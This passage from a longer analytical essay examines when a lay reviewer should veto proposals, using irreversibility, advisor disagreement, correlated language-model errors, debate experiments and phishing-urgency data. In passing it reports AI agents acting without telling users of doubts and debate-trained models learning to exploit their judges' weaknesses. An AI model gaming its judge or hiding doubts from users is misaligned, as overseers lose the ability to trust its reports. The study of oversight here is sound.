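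Clearing the wood now is worth 4 more than never clearing it, but 2 less than waiting a year and finding out. So the proposal's soundness depends on whether a refusal ends it or postpones it. A proposer can easily miss this. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. If a proposer reasons this way, its mistakes will be concentrated among irreversible proposals, and a lay reviewer can act on this without knowing anything about roads or forests. A proposer that already counts the value of waiting will have held such proposals back, so a reviewer who refuses more of them for the same reason counts that value twice.

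Refusing an action because it cannot be undone helps only if someone learns something during the delay. In its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three necessary elements, which are uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to gather new information. A lay reviewer who sends the road back and sees the same application a year later, with nothing added, has turned a gain of 4 into a gain of 2. Any investigation also has to be fairly accurate. If an expert's verdict is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, waiting for it is worth exactly 4, so the delay has gained nothing. A reviewer who refuses on these grounds should therefore state who is going to find out what, and by when.

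The argument for refusing an action because it cannot be undone is strongest for all-or-nothing choices, which most vetoes are. It can fail for choices about how much to do. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary from one period to the next.

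An undo function also helps only if people learn that the action was a mistake. The last row of the table is worth 8 only because people discover that the road was a mistake and restore the wood. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test on 13 AI models after adding a tool that could reverse the action, and agents that had held back before acted more. But users have no reason to undo an action if they aren't told it may be wrong. When the search had reported a second matching record, 11 of the 12 models that went ahead told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

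### Where the sign misleads

It can take a lot of knowledge to tell whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi had drafted labels for 536 software tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools, were more severe for 67 and were milder for 6. Neither set is known to be correct, so this measures disagreement rather than error, but the disagreement is large for someone who helped write the definitions.

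Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on details that no label on a tool could capture. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, closing and reopening a browser tab restored text typed into a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Restoring a file from a saved copy removed the agent's edit, but it also erased whatever a colleague had written since. People who have read a public message still know what it said after someone deletes it.

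The rule weakens quickly when the reviewer mislabels proposals. If 3% of irreversible proposals are flawed, and the reviewer recognises 70% of the irreversible proposals but mistakes 20% of the reversible ones for irreversible, the likelihood ratio drops from 2.5 to 1.3. The reviewer also lets through 30% of the irreversible proposals, losing much of the protection against serious errors that made the rule attractive.

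Harm can also build up through steps that each look reversible. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being reversible, the chance that all of them are is 37%. Kang and colleagues score a sequence by its weakest step, so a sequence of 100 steps that each score 0.99 also scores 0.99. They do not present the score as a probability, but a reviewer could easily read it as one. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% has a similar limitation, because Claude judged each call in isolation and the company could not see how calls combined. An action may also become irreversible after the reviewer approves it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, deleting a newly created database table restored the original state perfectly but destroyed a record that someone had added in the meantime.

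Stopping a bad action helps only if the situation stays recoverable without it. Sometimes refusing is the irreversible choice, as it can be for the patient with a bleeding brain, or when an offer expires tonight. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) gives an example with a simulated robot arm and a cube sliding towards the edge of a table. A trained detector predicted falls well enough that, given one case that ended in a fall and one that did not, it would have picked the right one about 98% of the time. But the arm could not reach round in front of the cube, so in the hardest setting the cube ended up out of reach in 95% of trials, whether or not a safety system overrode the robot's moves.

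### Should irreversible harm get special treatment?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", the declaration bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't require anyone to refuse every action that might be irreversible, and the words "cost-effective" allow governments to weigh what a precaution costs.

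The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued on both sides of this question. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) defends special precaution. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, as an investor pays to keep a choice open. For catastrophic harm, he separately recommends special precautions against the worst case. The comparison with an option also implies a limit, because an option can be too expensive. In the example of the wood, it is worth paying any price below 4 to keep the wood for a year while people find out its value.

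Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, attacks strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any step that carries a risk of serious harm. Regulating and doing nothing both carry such risks, so an official who applied the principle consistently could do neither. Sunstein does not object to the weaker claim that regulators may act without conclusive evidence. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, adds that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. Irreversibility can refer to the value of staying flexible, or to the loss of something unique and irreplaceable.

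A reviewer has to know which of these is meant. If the concern is flexibility, a refusal should lead to an inquiry and end when the inquiry does. If the proposal would destroy something unique, a permanent refusal might be justified because L is so large. Sunstein's objections refute a rule that ignores the drawbacks of refusing, but they don't refute either of these arguments, and neither argument requires irreversible proposals to be wrong more often than reversible ones.

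People may also lean towards or away from refusal for reasons unrelated to a proposal's merits. In questionnaire experiments that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published in 1988, people chose an option more often when the question presented it as the existing arrangement, a tendency called *status quo bias*. *Omission bias* is a preference for harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting. In a 1990 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people said they would not vaccinate a child even when the vaccine would kill fewer children than the disease.

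Status quo bias and omission bias can push a reviewer in opposite directions. Status quo bias favours refusing, because a refusal usually keeps things as they are. Omission bias favours whatever happens if the reviewer does nothing, so it favours letting a proposal through if it goes ahead unless someone objects, and leaving it blocked if it needs permission. The design of the approval process can therefore shift the reviewer's threshold without anyone intending it. Neither bias helps a reviewer tell flawed proposals from sound ones, and saying "it can't be undone" can make a refusal caused by either bias sound reasonable. An institution could check for such bias by describing the same two outcomes to two groups of reviewers and changing only which one counts as the present state.

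### Letting a machine supply the sign

When lay reviewers cannot tell whether an action is reversible, a program might tell them. Grinsztajn and colleagues define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability of returning to the starting state that any later behaviour could achieve. This is hard to compute directly, so they trained a neural network to predict which of two observations from an agent's history came first. Two situations that occur in either order can presumably be reached from each other, but if one always comes first, the step from it to the other is probably irreversible. They proved that when the estimated chance of the earlier situation coming after the later one is close to zero, the agent's chance of returning is also close to zero, as long as it keeps behaving the same way.

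Grinsztajn and colleagues also used their reversibility estimate as a veto. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal without trampling grass, and the program rejected any move with an estimated reversibility below 0.2. The agent learned more slowly but never trampled the grass. They warn that a threshold set too low misses irreversible actions, while one set too high can stop the agent from learning its task. Even a reversible action can be laborious to undo. In one position of the puzzle game Sokoban, undoing a single push of a box took at least 17 moves.

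Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, criticise the method. Its network learns from one agent's habits, so it may treat an action as irreversible only because that agent never happened to reverse it. The method also looks only a limited time ahead, applies a single threshold everywhere, and cannot repair a bad step. Their alternative counts how often an agent returns to a state within a set number of steps, and restores the agent's previous state when a move turns out badly. It cut falls from a simulated cliff by more than 99.8%. When they removed parts of the system one by one, they found that the ability to go back was the critical component. Simulations provide that ability automatically, but it is missing in the cases where a reviewer most needs a warning.

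Shaik and Venkataraman point to another gap. The order of events cannot distinguish an object lying out of reach on the floor from one resting safely on a table, because both look the same from one moment to the next. They instead save the complete state of a simulation, search for a way back and restore the saved state. Detectors trained on the resulting labels were very accurate. When they simply asked Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier that used the same model's internal features scored above 0.95, but such detectors did not carry over to very different tasks.

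The models tested in *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) correctly classified whether phone actions were reversible between 47% and 67% of the time. Those models and Qwen2-VL date from 2024, and current models may well do better. They would still need facts about the particular case, such as whether a backup exists and who has permission to restore it. Even labels from people who know the tools can conflict. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own labels with the hints that 481 tools carried, and the two disagreed on whether to ask for approval in 61 cases.

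A short statement of what an undo requires would help a reviewer more than the word "reversible". It could say what someone has saved, who can restore it, until when, and what later work the restoration would destroy. A machine estimate of reversibility can also trigger a referral to a person instead of a refusal. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to judge whether a robot is already in a state it cannot leave, and uses that judgment to help decide when to call a person.

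## Refusing because advisors disagree

An advisor's objection may show a lay reviewer that a proposal contains a mistake, whereas knowing that an action is irreversible mainly shows how bad a mistake would be. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a railway system around Gothenburg that used disagreement as a reason to stop. Two separately written programs controlled the points and signals, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. Nobody had to know which program was right, and stopping the trains was safe while someone found out.

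A lay reviewer can follow a similar rule and refuse every proposal to which at least one advisor objects. Suppose n advisors examine each proposal independently. Each of them misses a flaw with probability m and objects to a sound proposal with probability d. A flawed proposal goes ahead only if all the advisors miss the flaw, and a sound one only if none of them objects, so

h = 1 − mⁿ and f = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

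If m is 0.4 and d is 0.05, a single advisor gives a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Three advisors raise these rates to about 94% and 14%. Discrimination (d-prime) rises from 1.9 to 2.6, even though the reviewer only checks whether any advisor objects. The same arithmetic applies if each advisor has their own veto.

Each extra advisor also adds another chance of a mistaken objection, and the likelihood ratio falls from 12 with one advisor to 6.6 with three. If 1% of proposals are flawed and L is 50 times B, extra refusals are worthwhile only if their likelihood ratio is at least 2. The refusals that a second advisor adds have a ratio of 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a third advisor and 0.9 for a fourth, so it is best to ask three.

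### A blind spot that all the advisors share

These figures depend on the advisors missing different flaws. If there is instead a probability c that a flaw is one no advisor would notice, h cannot exceed 1 − c, however many advisors the reviewer asks.

Let c be 0.3, and let each advisor still miss 40% of flaws overall. The blind spot accounts for 30 of those 40 percentage points. The other 10 come from the remaining 70% of flaws, so each advisor misses one in seven of those. In general,

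h = (1 − c) · [1 − ((m − c)/(1 − c))ⁿ],

which for three advisors is 0.7 × (1 − (1/7)³), or about 70%.

| Advisors | h if independent | h with the blind spot | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 70% | 40% |

Testing the advisors one at a time would give the same results in both cases. With the stakes above, three independent advisors gain 327B per thousand proposals. Three advisors with the blind spot gain 208B, which is less than the 251B one of them would gain alone.

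Testing advisors in pairs is better, but it still doesn't show how many flaws they would catch as a group. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the average correlation between pairs of models' errors does not determine how often all the models fail together. If three advisors each miss 40% of flaws, and the misses of any two have a correlation of 0.42, the share of flaws caught by at least one advisor could be anywhere from 74% to 88%. Finding the actual figure requires giving all three the same flawed proposals and counting how many they all miss.

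### How often advisors make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and then they ran it on a million more.

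Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program also failed on all of them.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves the common misunderstandings.

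If testing does have that effect, the flaws left in a proposal after a careful proposer has checked it would disproportionately be ones that the advisors also miss. The experiment covered only one problem, though, and the programs were short. Two programs that fail on the same input don't always give the same wrong output, so comparing outputs would have exposed some of the joint failures.

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people are experimenting with the approach again. Extra AI advisors are cheap for the same reason, so it matters how often different models make the same mistakes.

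Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and how 71 models answered about 14,000. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the smaller group they did so 60% of the time, against 33% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

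In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are, adjusting for accuracy because two good models will often agree just by both being right. Their score is the agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show, divided by the maximum possible excess. It also uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers were right. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the candidates' real accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. An AI advisor may therefore miss more flaws when the proposer is a similar model.

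Newer tests had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models were more accurate than open-weight models (which anyone can download) at judging which of two responses was better, but also shared more of their errors. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different providers, almost the same as the 0.40 for versions of Google's Gemini. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about pictures were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

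So a weaker advisor can be the better addition if its mistakes are different. In the example with the blind spot, adding a second advisor like the first raises the catch rate from 60% to 69%. Adding one who catches only 40% of flaws, but independently of the first, raises it to 76%. This may make people useful advisors to add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because all forecasters look wrong when something surprising happens, but that applies to people too.

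Asking one model repeatedly does little to reduce the errors it shares with other models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), each model's answers to an estimation question varied independently around its own average, so pooling them removed that variation. But different models' averages were wrong in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme errors. Mistakes in the answer key can produce this pattern, but they explained little of it here.

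These studies give a rough estimate of c if we treat the best model's answers as proposals and the other models as advisors. In a pool of 15 models that Chen tested on a mix of mostly easy questions, the best model was wrong 7.7% of the time and all 15 were wrong 3.3% of the time, so no other model had the right answer on 43% of the best model's errors. On a harder set the share was 20%. Both figures rest on few questions, since every model failed on only 16 questions in the first set and 6 in the second. They are also upper limits on c, because models that give different wrong answers still disagree.

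*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results for another 15 models. The best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%, so another model had the right answer for at least 83% of the best model's errors. But a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. A reviewer who followed the majority would therefore do worse than one who trusted the best model. Refusing whenever any model disagreed with the best one would catch most of its errors, but it would also block a correct answer whenever any of the other fourteen models got the question wrong.

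### Which expert to believe

A reviewer who refuses whenever an advisor objects never has to decide which advisor is right. To overrule mistaken objections, the reviewer has to choose between advisors who all know more than the reviewer does. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, assessments by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records.

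The arguments are the hardest to use, because judging one means judging its premises and how well they support the conclusion, which a lay reviewer by definition can't do. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every point and the other repeatedly fails to, a novice may infer that the first knows more, even without following the points. He concedes that a practised debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are. A reviewer can ignore fluency and count only the points left unanswered, but this is weak protection against an advisor who can produce a plausible reply to anything, as a language model usually can.

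A veto holder can count experts without understanding the proposal. Goldman objects that some of the experts may be followers who believe whatever their guru believes. His proof also covers followers who sometimes disagree with the guru. Suppose a second expert endorses 80% of what the first endorses, and is just as likely to do so when the first is wrong as when the first is right. The second expert's agreement then adds no evidence. It adds evidence only if the second expert would sometimes have noticed the first one's mistake, for instance by running their own experiment or critically examining the first one's reasons.

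The philosopher John Pollock replied that a novice may presume that experts' opinions are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field are so often influenced by the same third person. The measurements of language models support Goldman, so a reviewer should presume that these advisors, at least, share errors until a test shows otherwise.

Credentials are also easy to check, but they show that someone satisfied the people who award them, and those people may make the same errors. Goldman answers that a novice can sometimes trace a credential back to people with a proven record. If those people are good at the subject, the people they train probably are too.

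An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap alone does not prove bias, since companies might pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Comparing interests doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field exaggerates its results to attract funding. Goldman claims only that a clear difference between two experts' interests is legitimate evidence, and that seems right.

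Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence about which advisor to trust. He argues that someone with no opinions on a subject can still tell who has been right about it, because a claim may need expertise to judge at one time and not at another. Only an expert can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A reviewer can likewise see whether a repaired machine runs. Refused proposals leave no such record, and flaws in some approved ones appear too late, so an advisor's record may have to come from seeded tests.

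Some philosophers doubt the whole approach. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that a novice who assesses the experts' reliability will not reliably reach a better justified judgement. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. The first objection is weaker against a veto, because a reviewer can have good grounds to refuse or refer a proposal without a justified opinion about who is right. If Mizrahi is right, m and c are larger than people assume, and an organisation can measure both.

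### Letting the advisors argue

An ignorant judge can sometimes decide well by listening to opposed parties. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study people who want to influence a decision and can provide verifiable information. A well-informed and suspicious judge may need only one such person to decide well, because the judge knows what evidence to expect and can draw conclusions if it is missing. Competition between interested parties does not generally help a naive judge decide well, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, there must be someone who wants the truth known, whatever it is.

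Suppose one advisor gains if the owner of the SmartVault approves a plan, and another gains if the owner refuses it. Both know whether the plan is flawed and can prove it in a way the owner can check. The advisor who gains from the correct decision will show the proof, so the owner can decide correctly without prior knowledge or shrewdness.

An advisor who always gains from a refusal will object to every proposal, so a strictly lay reviewer, who cannot check the proof, learns nothing from the objection. Adding advisors doesn't always help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence is costly, adding another informed party can leave the decision-maker worse off, because each has less reason to disclose if the other might.

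To use disagreement as a warning, the person holding the veto needs advisors who object only when they see something wrong. Debate, by contrast, assigns people or AI systems to opposite sides, so they always disagree and the judge has to learn from what they say.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn this way. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known technology and another argued for the opposite, false statement, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Human judges without expertise in the subject chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

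The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and with 507 participants spread over five experiments, it isn't clearly above 50%. If the judges had been approving and refusing the statements, and had erred equally often in both directions, their likelihood ratio would have been about 1.4. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which gives a ratio of 1.9 on the same assumption. The participants lacked only background knowledge, so debate would probably be less help to a lay reviewer in the strict sense.

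Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one set-up, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In most settings, debate did not help the AI judges nearly as much as it helped people.

Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that help explain when debate works. Debate beat a single advisor in a 2023 test in which the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In a 2024 study where debaters had no such advantage, judges who read debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without them. A 2026 study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying the answers. A hidden text also gives debaters something definite to quote at each other, which is perhaps as close as these experiments come to Milgrom and Roberts's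 verifiable evidence. In another 2026 experiment, models trained through debate became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A reviewer could combine the two methods by waiting for a genuine objection and then letting the advisors argue about it. Suppose the reviewer has the three advisors with the blind spot and, after hearing the argument, upholds 57.6% of correct objections and 42.4% of mistaken ones. The catch rate drops from 70% to 40% and the false rejection rate from 14% to 6%. At a base rate of 1%, with L at 50 times B, the veto gains 141B per thousand proposals, compared with 208B if the reviewer refuses at every objection. With L at 20 times B, hearing the argument gains about 20B, while automatic refusal loses about 2B. A reviewer should therefore be less willing to let a persuasive reply override an objection when a flawed proposal would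 do more harm.

### Hard proposals and unanimous advice

Advisors also disagree about sound proposals, especially difficult ones. Suppose a fifth of proposals are hard, and each advisor mistakenly objects to 17% of the sound hard proposals and 2% of the sound easy ones, which still averages 5%. Three independent advisors would then block 43% of the sound hard proposals and 6% of the sound easy ones. If they catch 94% of flaws in both groups, the likelihood ratio of an objection is about 16 for an easy proposal and 2.2 for a hard one.

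A better-informed proposer may be most useful on hard proposals. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as a mistake. The same judges overrated weaker models whose errors they shared. An advisor who knows less than the proposer can therefore object to the proposer's best work and approve its ordinary mistakes. Hard proposals may also be flawed more often, so an objection to one is still some evidence of a problem, but it justifies a referral better than a final refusal.

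Unanimous approval can mislead in the opposite direction. At a base rate of 1%, if three independent advisors all approve a proposal, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 0.08%. If they share the blind spot from the earlier example, it falls only to 0.35%, and further approvals then raise it. Ten approvals in a row bring it to 0.50%, and 24 bring it slightly above the original 1%. This happens because about one advisor in twenty should mistakenly object to a sound proposal, while none object to a flaw in the blind spot. A shared blind spot therefore becomes a more likely explanation when a large group has no objections. This calculation assumes that mistaken objections are independent. If they cluster on hard proposals, unanimity about an easy one is much less suspicious.

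Advisors may also agree because they have talked to each other. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges deliberate, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong, even though those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of dissimilar judges. An organisation that uses disagreement as a warning sign should therefore record each advisor's verdict before they discuss the proposal, since a withdrawn objection may have been correct.

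## Refusing because a proposal is urgent, odd or implausible

A lay reviewer without advisors can still notice when a proposal is urgent, is unlike any before it, or seems unworkable. Urgency can be evidence of a flaw, because someone who gains from avoiding scrutiny has a reason to press for speed. Proposers can learn to avoid all these signs, but until they do, the reviewer may get some use out of them.

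### How rare emergencies have to be

Suppose that a share e of all proposals concern true emergencies, and that these are flawed as often as any others. Everyone presses for speed in a true emergency. The rest of the time, only people with a flawed proposal press for speed, and they do so with probability s. A reviewer who refuses everything urgent then has

h = e + (1 − e)·s and f = e,

which makes the likelihood ratio 1 + s·(1 − e)/e. The table shows what happens if s is 0.3.

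| True emergencies (e) | Catch rate (h) | False rejection rate (f) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 2% | 15.7 |
| 10% | 37% | 10% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 51% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |

In an office that plans next year's building work, a demand for an answer within the hour is strong evidence that something is wrong. The same demand is almost no evidence of a problem in a hospital emergency department, even though the people making proposals there are no more honest.

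A sound proposal in an emergency is probably worth more than the average one, since nobody can come back to it later, so refusing it also loses more. If 1% of proposals are flawed, 10% are true emergencies and L is 50 times B, the rule stops 3.7 flawed proposals and 99 sound ones in every thousand. That is a net gain of 86B if each sound proposal is worth B, but a net loss of 112B if each is worth 3B.

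The reviewer can do better by checking the deadline, which often takes no expertise. A reviewer who can't judge a contract may still be able to call the other party and ask when the offer ends. Suppose such checks confirm 80% of true emergencies and never confirm an invented one. If the reviewer refuses only the urgent proposals whose deadlines they can't confirm, they catch 29% of flawed proposals and block 2% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 3.7 to 14.5, and the rule gains about 86B even if each sound emergency proposal is worth 3B.

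Many people with good proposals are impatient too. If they press for speed in a tenth of cases that aren't emergencies, the ratio in the 10% row falls from 3.7 to 1.9, slightly below the break-even ratio of about 2 for these stakes. An organisation that lets everyone mark everything as urgent therefore loses most of the information that urgency could provide.

The argument also depends on the proposer having something to hide. A system that is sincerely mistaken has no reason to hurry anyone, so s would be zero and the ratio would be 1. Urgency could still help identify flawed proposals if haste causes mistakes. If 3% of emergency proposals and 1% of others are flawed, the ratio is about 2.5, the same as for irreversible proposals with those error rates.

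### Who decides when time is short

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate proposes a project and his superior can always overrule him. If she learns what the available projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because on average it brings her a fraction α of what her favourite would. The subordinate then has real authority even though she keeps the right to overrule him.

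They then let the opportunity expire after a time T, with the superior starting to investigate only once she has the proposal. Each day of delay costs her a day of the project's benefits, but it also gives her a chance to find out what the projects are worth. If future benefits count as much as present ones, she should approve without looking whenever

α/(1 − α) ≥ λ·T,

where λ is the rate at which she would start to learn the answer. Say that α is 0.8 and λ is 10% a day. She should then approve any proposal at once if the opportunity lasts 40 days or less. If it lasts 60 days and λ stays constant, she should investigate for 20 days and then approve it even if she still doesn't understand it, which will happen about 14% of the time. With a less trustworthy subordinate, whose α is 0.5, she should start checking once the opportunity lasts more than 10 days.

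A lay reviewer in the strict sense has a λ of zero. By this reasoning, the reviewer should approve every proposal immediately, urgent or not, as long as proposals do more good than harm on average. Urgency still matters because it rules out a referral, for example when an expert needs three days and the decision is due tonight. A veto holder also gains less from understanding a proposal than Aghion and Tirole's superior, because the superior can substitute a better project and the veto holder can only refuse.

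The same model suggests why urgency might be a warning sign. A subordinate whose project suits the superior only loses by submitting it late. One whose project doesn't suit her might gain, because the superior is less likely to overrule it when little time remains. Aghion and Tirole remark that she might therefore treat lateness as a warning and give late proposals substantial attention, though they don't analyse this formally. But lateness would then make her suspicious when checking is least worthwhile. They mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to approve the annual report or the thesis if they first get involved when it is finished.

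### What people catch in suspicious emails

Some of the best measurements of how people use outward signs come from studies of phishing emails, which imitate legitimate messages to get people to open a harmful link or hand over a password. Only the sender knows what the message is for, so the recipient may have nothing but urgency, a strange request or an unfamiliar address to judge it by.

In the two experiments of *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016), people behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to detect phishing still left them vulnerable. *Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) gives the rates for 250 people, 152 of them from the earlier work. Each person read a short cartoon about phishing, then sorted 38 emails to a fictional office worker, half of them phishing. They caught 58% of the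 phishing emails and rejected 24% of the legitimate ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.4 and, under the bell-curve model, a d-prime of about 0.9.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When they were 90–99% sure of their answer about a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time. The hardest phishing email fooled about 85% of them. Many also failed an attention check because they were suspicious of its instruction to answer that the email was not phishing.

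People did much better in a newer experiment. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to help write emails addressed to staff at an invented energy company. Thirty people learned nine signs of phishing, took a quiz and sorted the emails. On the 146 emails in the final set, they caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and rejected 11.2% of the legitimate ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.7 and a d-prime of about 1.9.

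Winokur and colleagues also recorded which emails contained each of six signs. Their counts are enough to work out how well a reviewer would do by refusing every email with a particular sign and considering nothing else.

| Sign | In phishing emails (h) | In legitimate emails (f) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent language | 62% | 10% | 6.0 |
| Request for personal information | 32% | 6% | 4.9 |
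| External sender | 74% | 18% | 4.1 |
| Generic greeting | 61% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Link | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| Attachment | 28% | 25% | 1.1 |

Refusing every urgent email would have worked nearly as well as the participants' judgments after reading the whole email. But Winokur and colleagues chose the mixture of signs themselves, so these proportions don't measure real mail. Before analysing the results, they also dropped 23 of 169 candidate emails, largely because the signs were contradictory or ambiguous. A real inbox contains many ambiguous emails, so the experiment probably overstates how accurate both the signs and the participants would be there.

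*Phishing Codebook* (2024) found urgency cues in 35% of the real phishing emails in one collection, so a rule of rejecting urgent emails would have missed almost two-thirds of them. The collection contained no legitimate emails, so we can't calculate a false rejection rate from it. The likelihood ratio would be about 3.4 if 10% of legitimate emails were urgent, as in the invented company, but 1 if 35% were, in which case urgency would not help distinguish phishing from legitimate email.

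The bottom half of the table shows a general problem with lists of warning signs. Most phishing emails contain a link, but so do most ordinary ones. Doctors face the same problem with "red flags", features such as unexplained weight loss that may point to a serious disease behind a common complaint. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients with back pain have such a disease, and that a red flag is present in 8 of them and in 300 of the other 990. The flag has a catch rate of 80%, but only 8 of the 308 flagged patients have the disease. A checklist based on what past disasters had in common will tend to contain signs like this, because nobody asked how often they accompany good outcomes.

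Extra warning signs made participants in Winokur and colleagues' study more likely to reject an email, whether or not it was phishing. Each additional sign raised the odds of catching a phishing email by about 46% and lowered the odds of accepting a legitimate one by about 32%.

### Urgency as pressure

Urgent language can make a message look suspicious, but it can also hurry the reader into obeying. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), average susceptibility was 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without, though the emails may have differed in other ways that explain part of the gap. A reviewer who is hurried by urgency is least likely to refuse when this warning sign is present. Winokur and colleagues' participants had just learned that urgent language is a sign of phishing, which might be why additional signs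 helped them.

The kind of threat may matter as well. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* found that time pressure made people significantly more likely to fall for frauds that offered to save them from a loss, but not for frauds that promised a gain. Its explanation is that people reject an offer of easy money at once because it already looks too good to be true, but need time to see through a false warning. If so, a lay reviewer should be most careful when told that something terrible will happen unless they agree right now, although they would hear the same warning in a true emergency.

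Reviewers who look for warning signs can still miss the most informative one. In the emails Canfield and colleagues used, the web address was the most reliable clue, but *The Geometry of Suspicion* describes an earlier study in which people rarely held the pointer over a link to see where it led.

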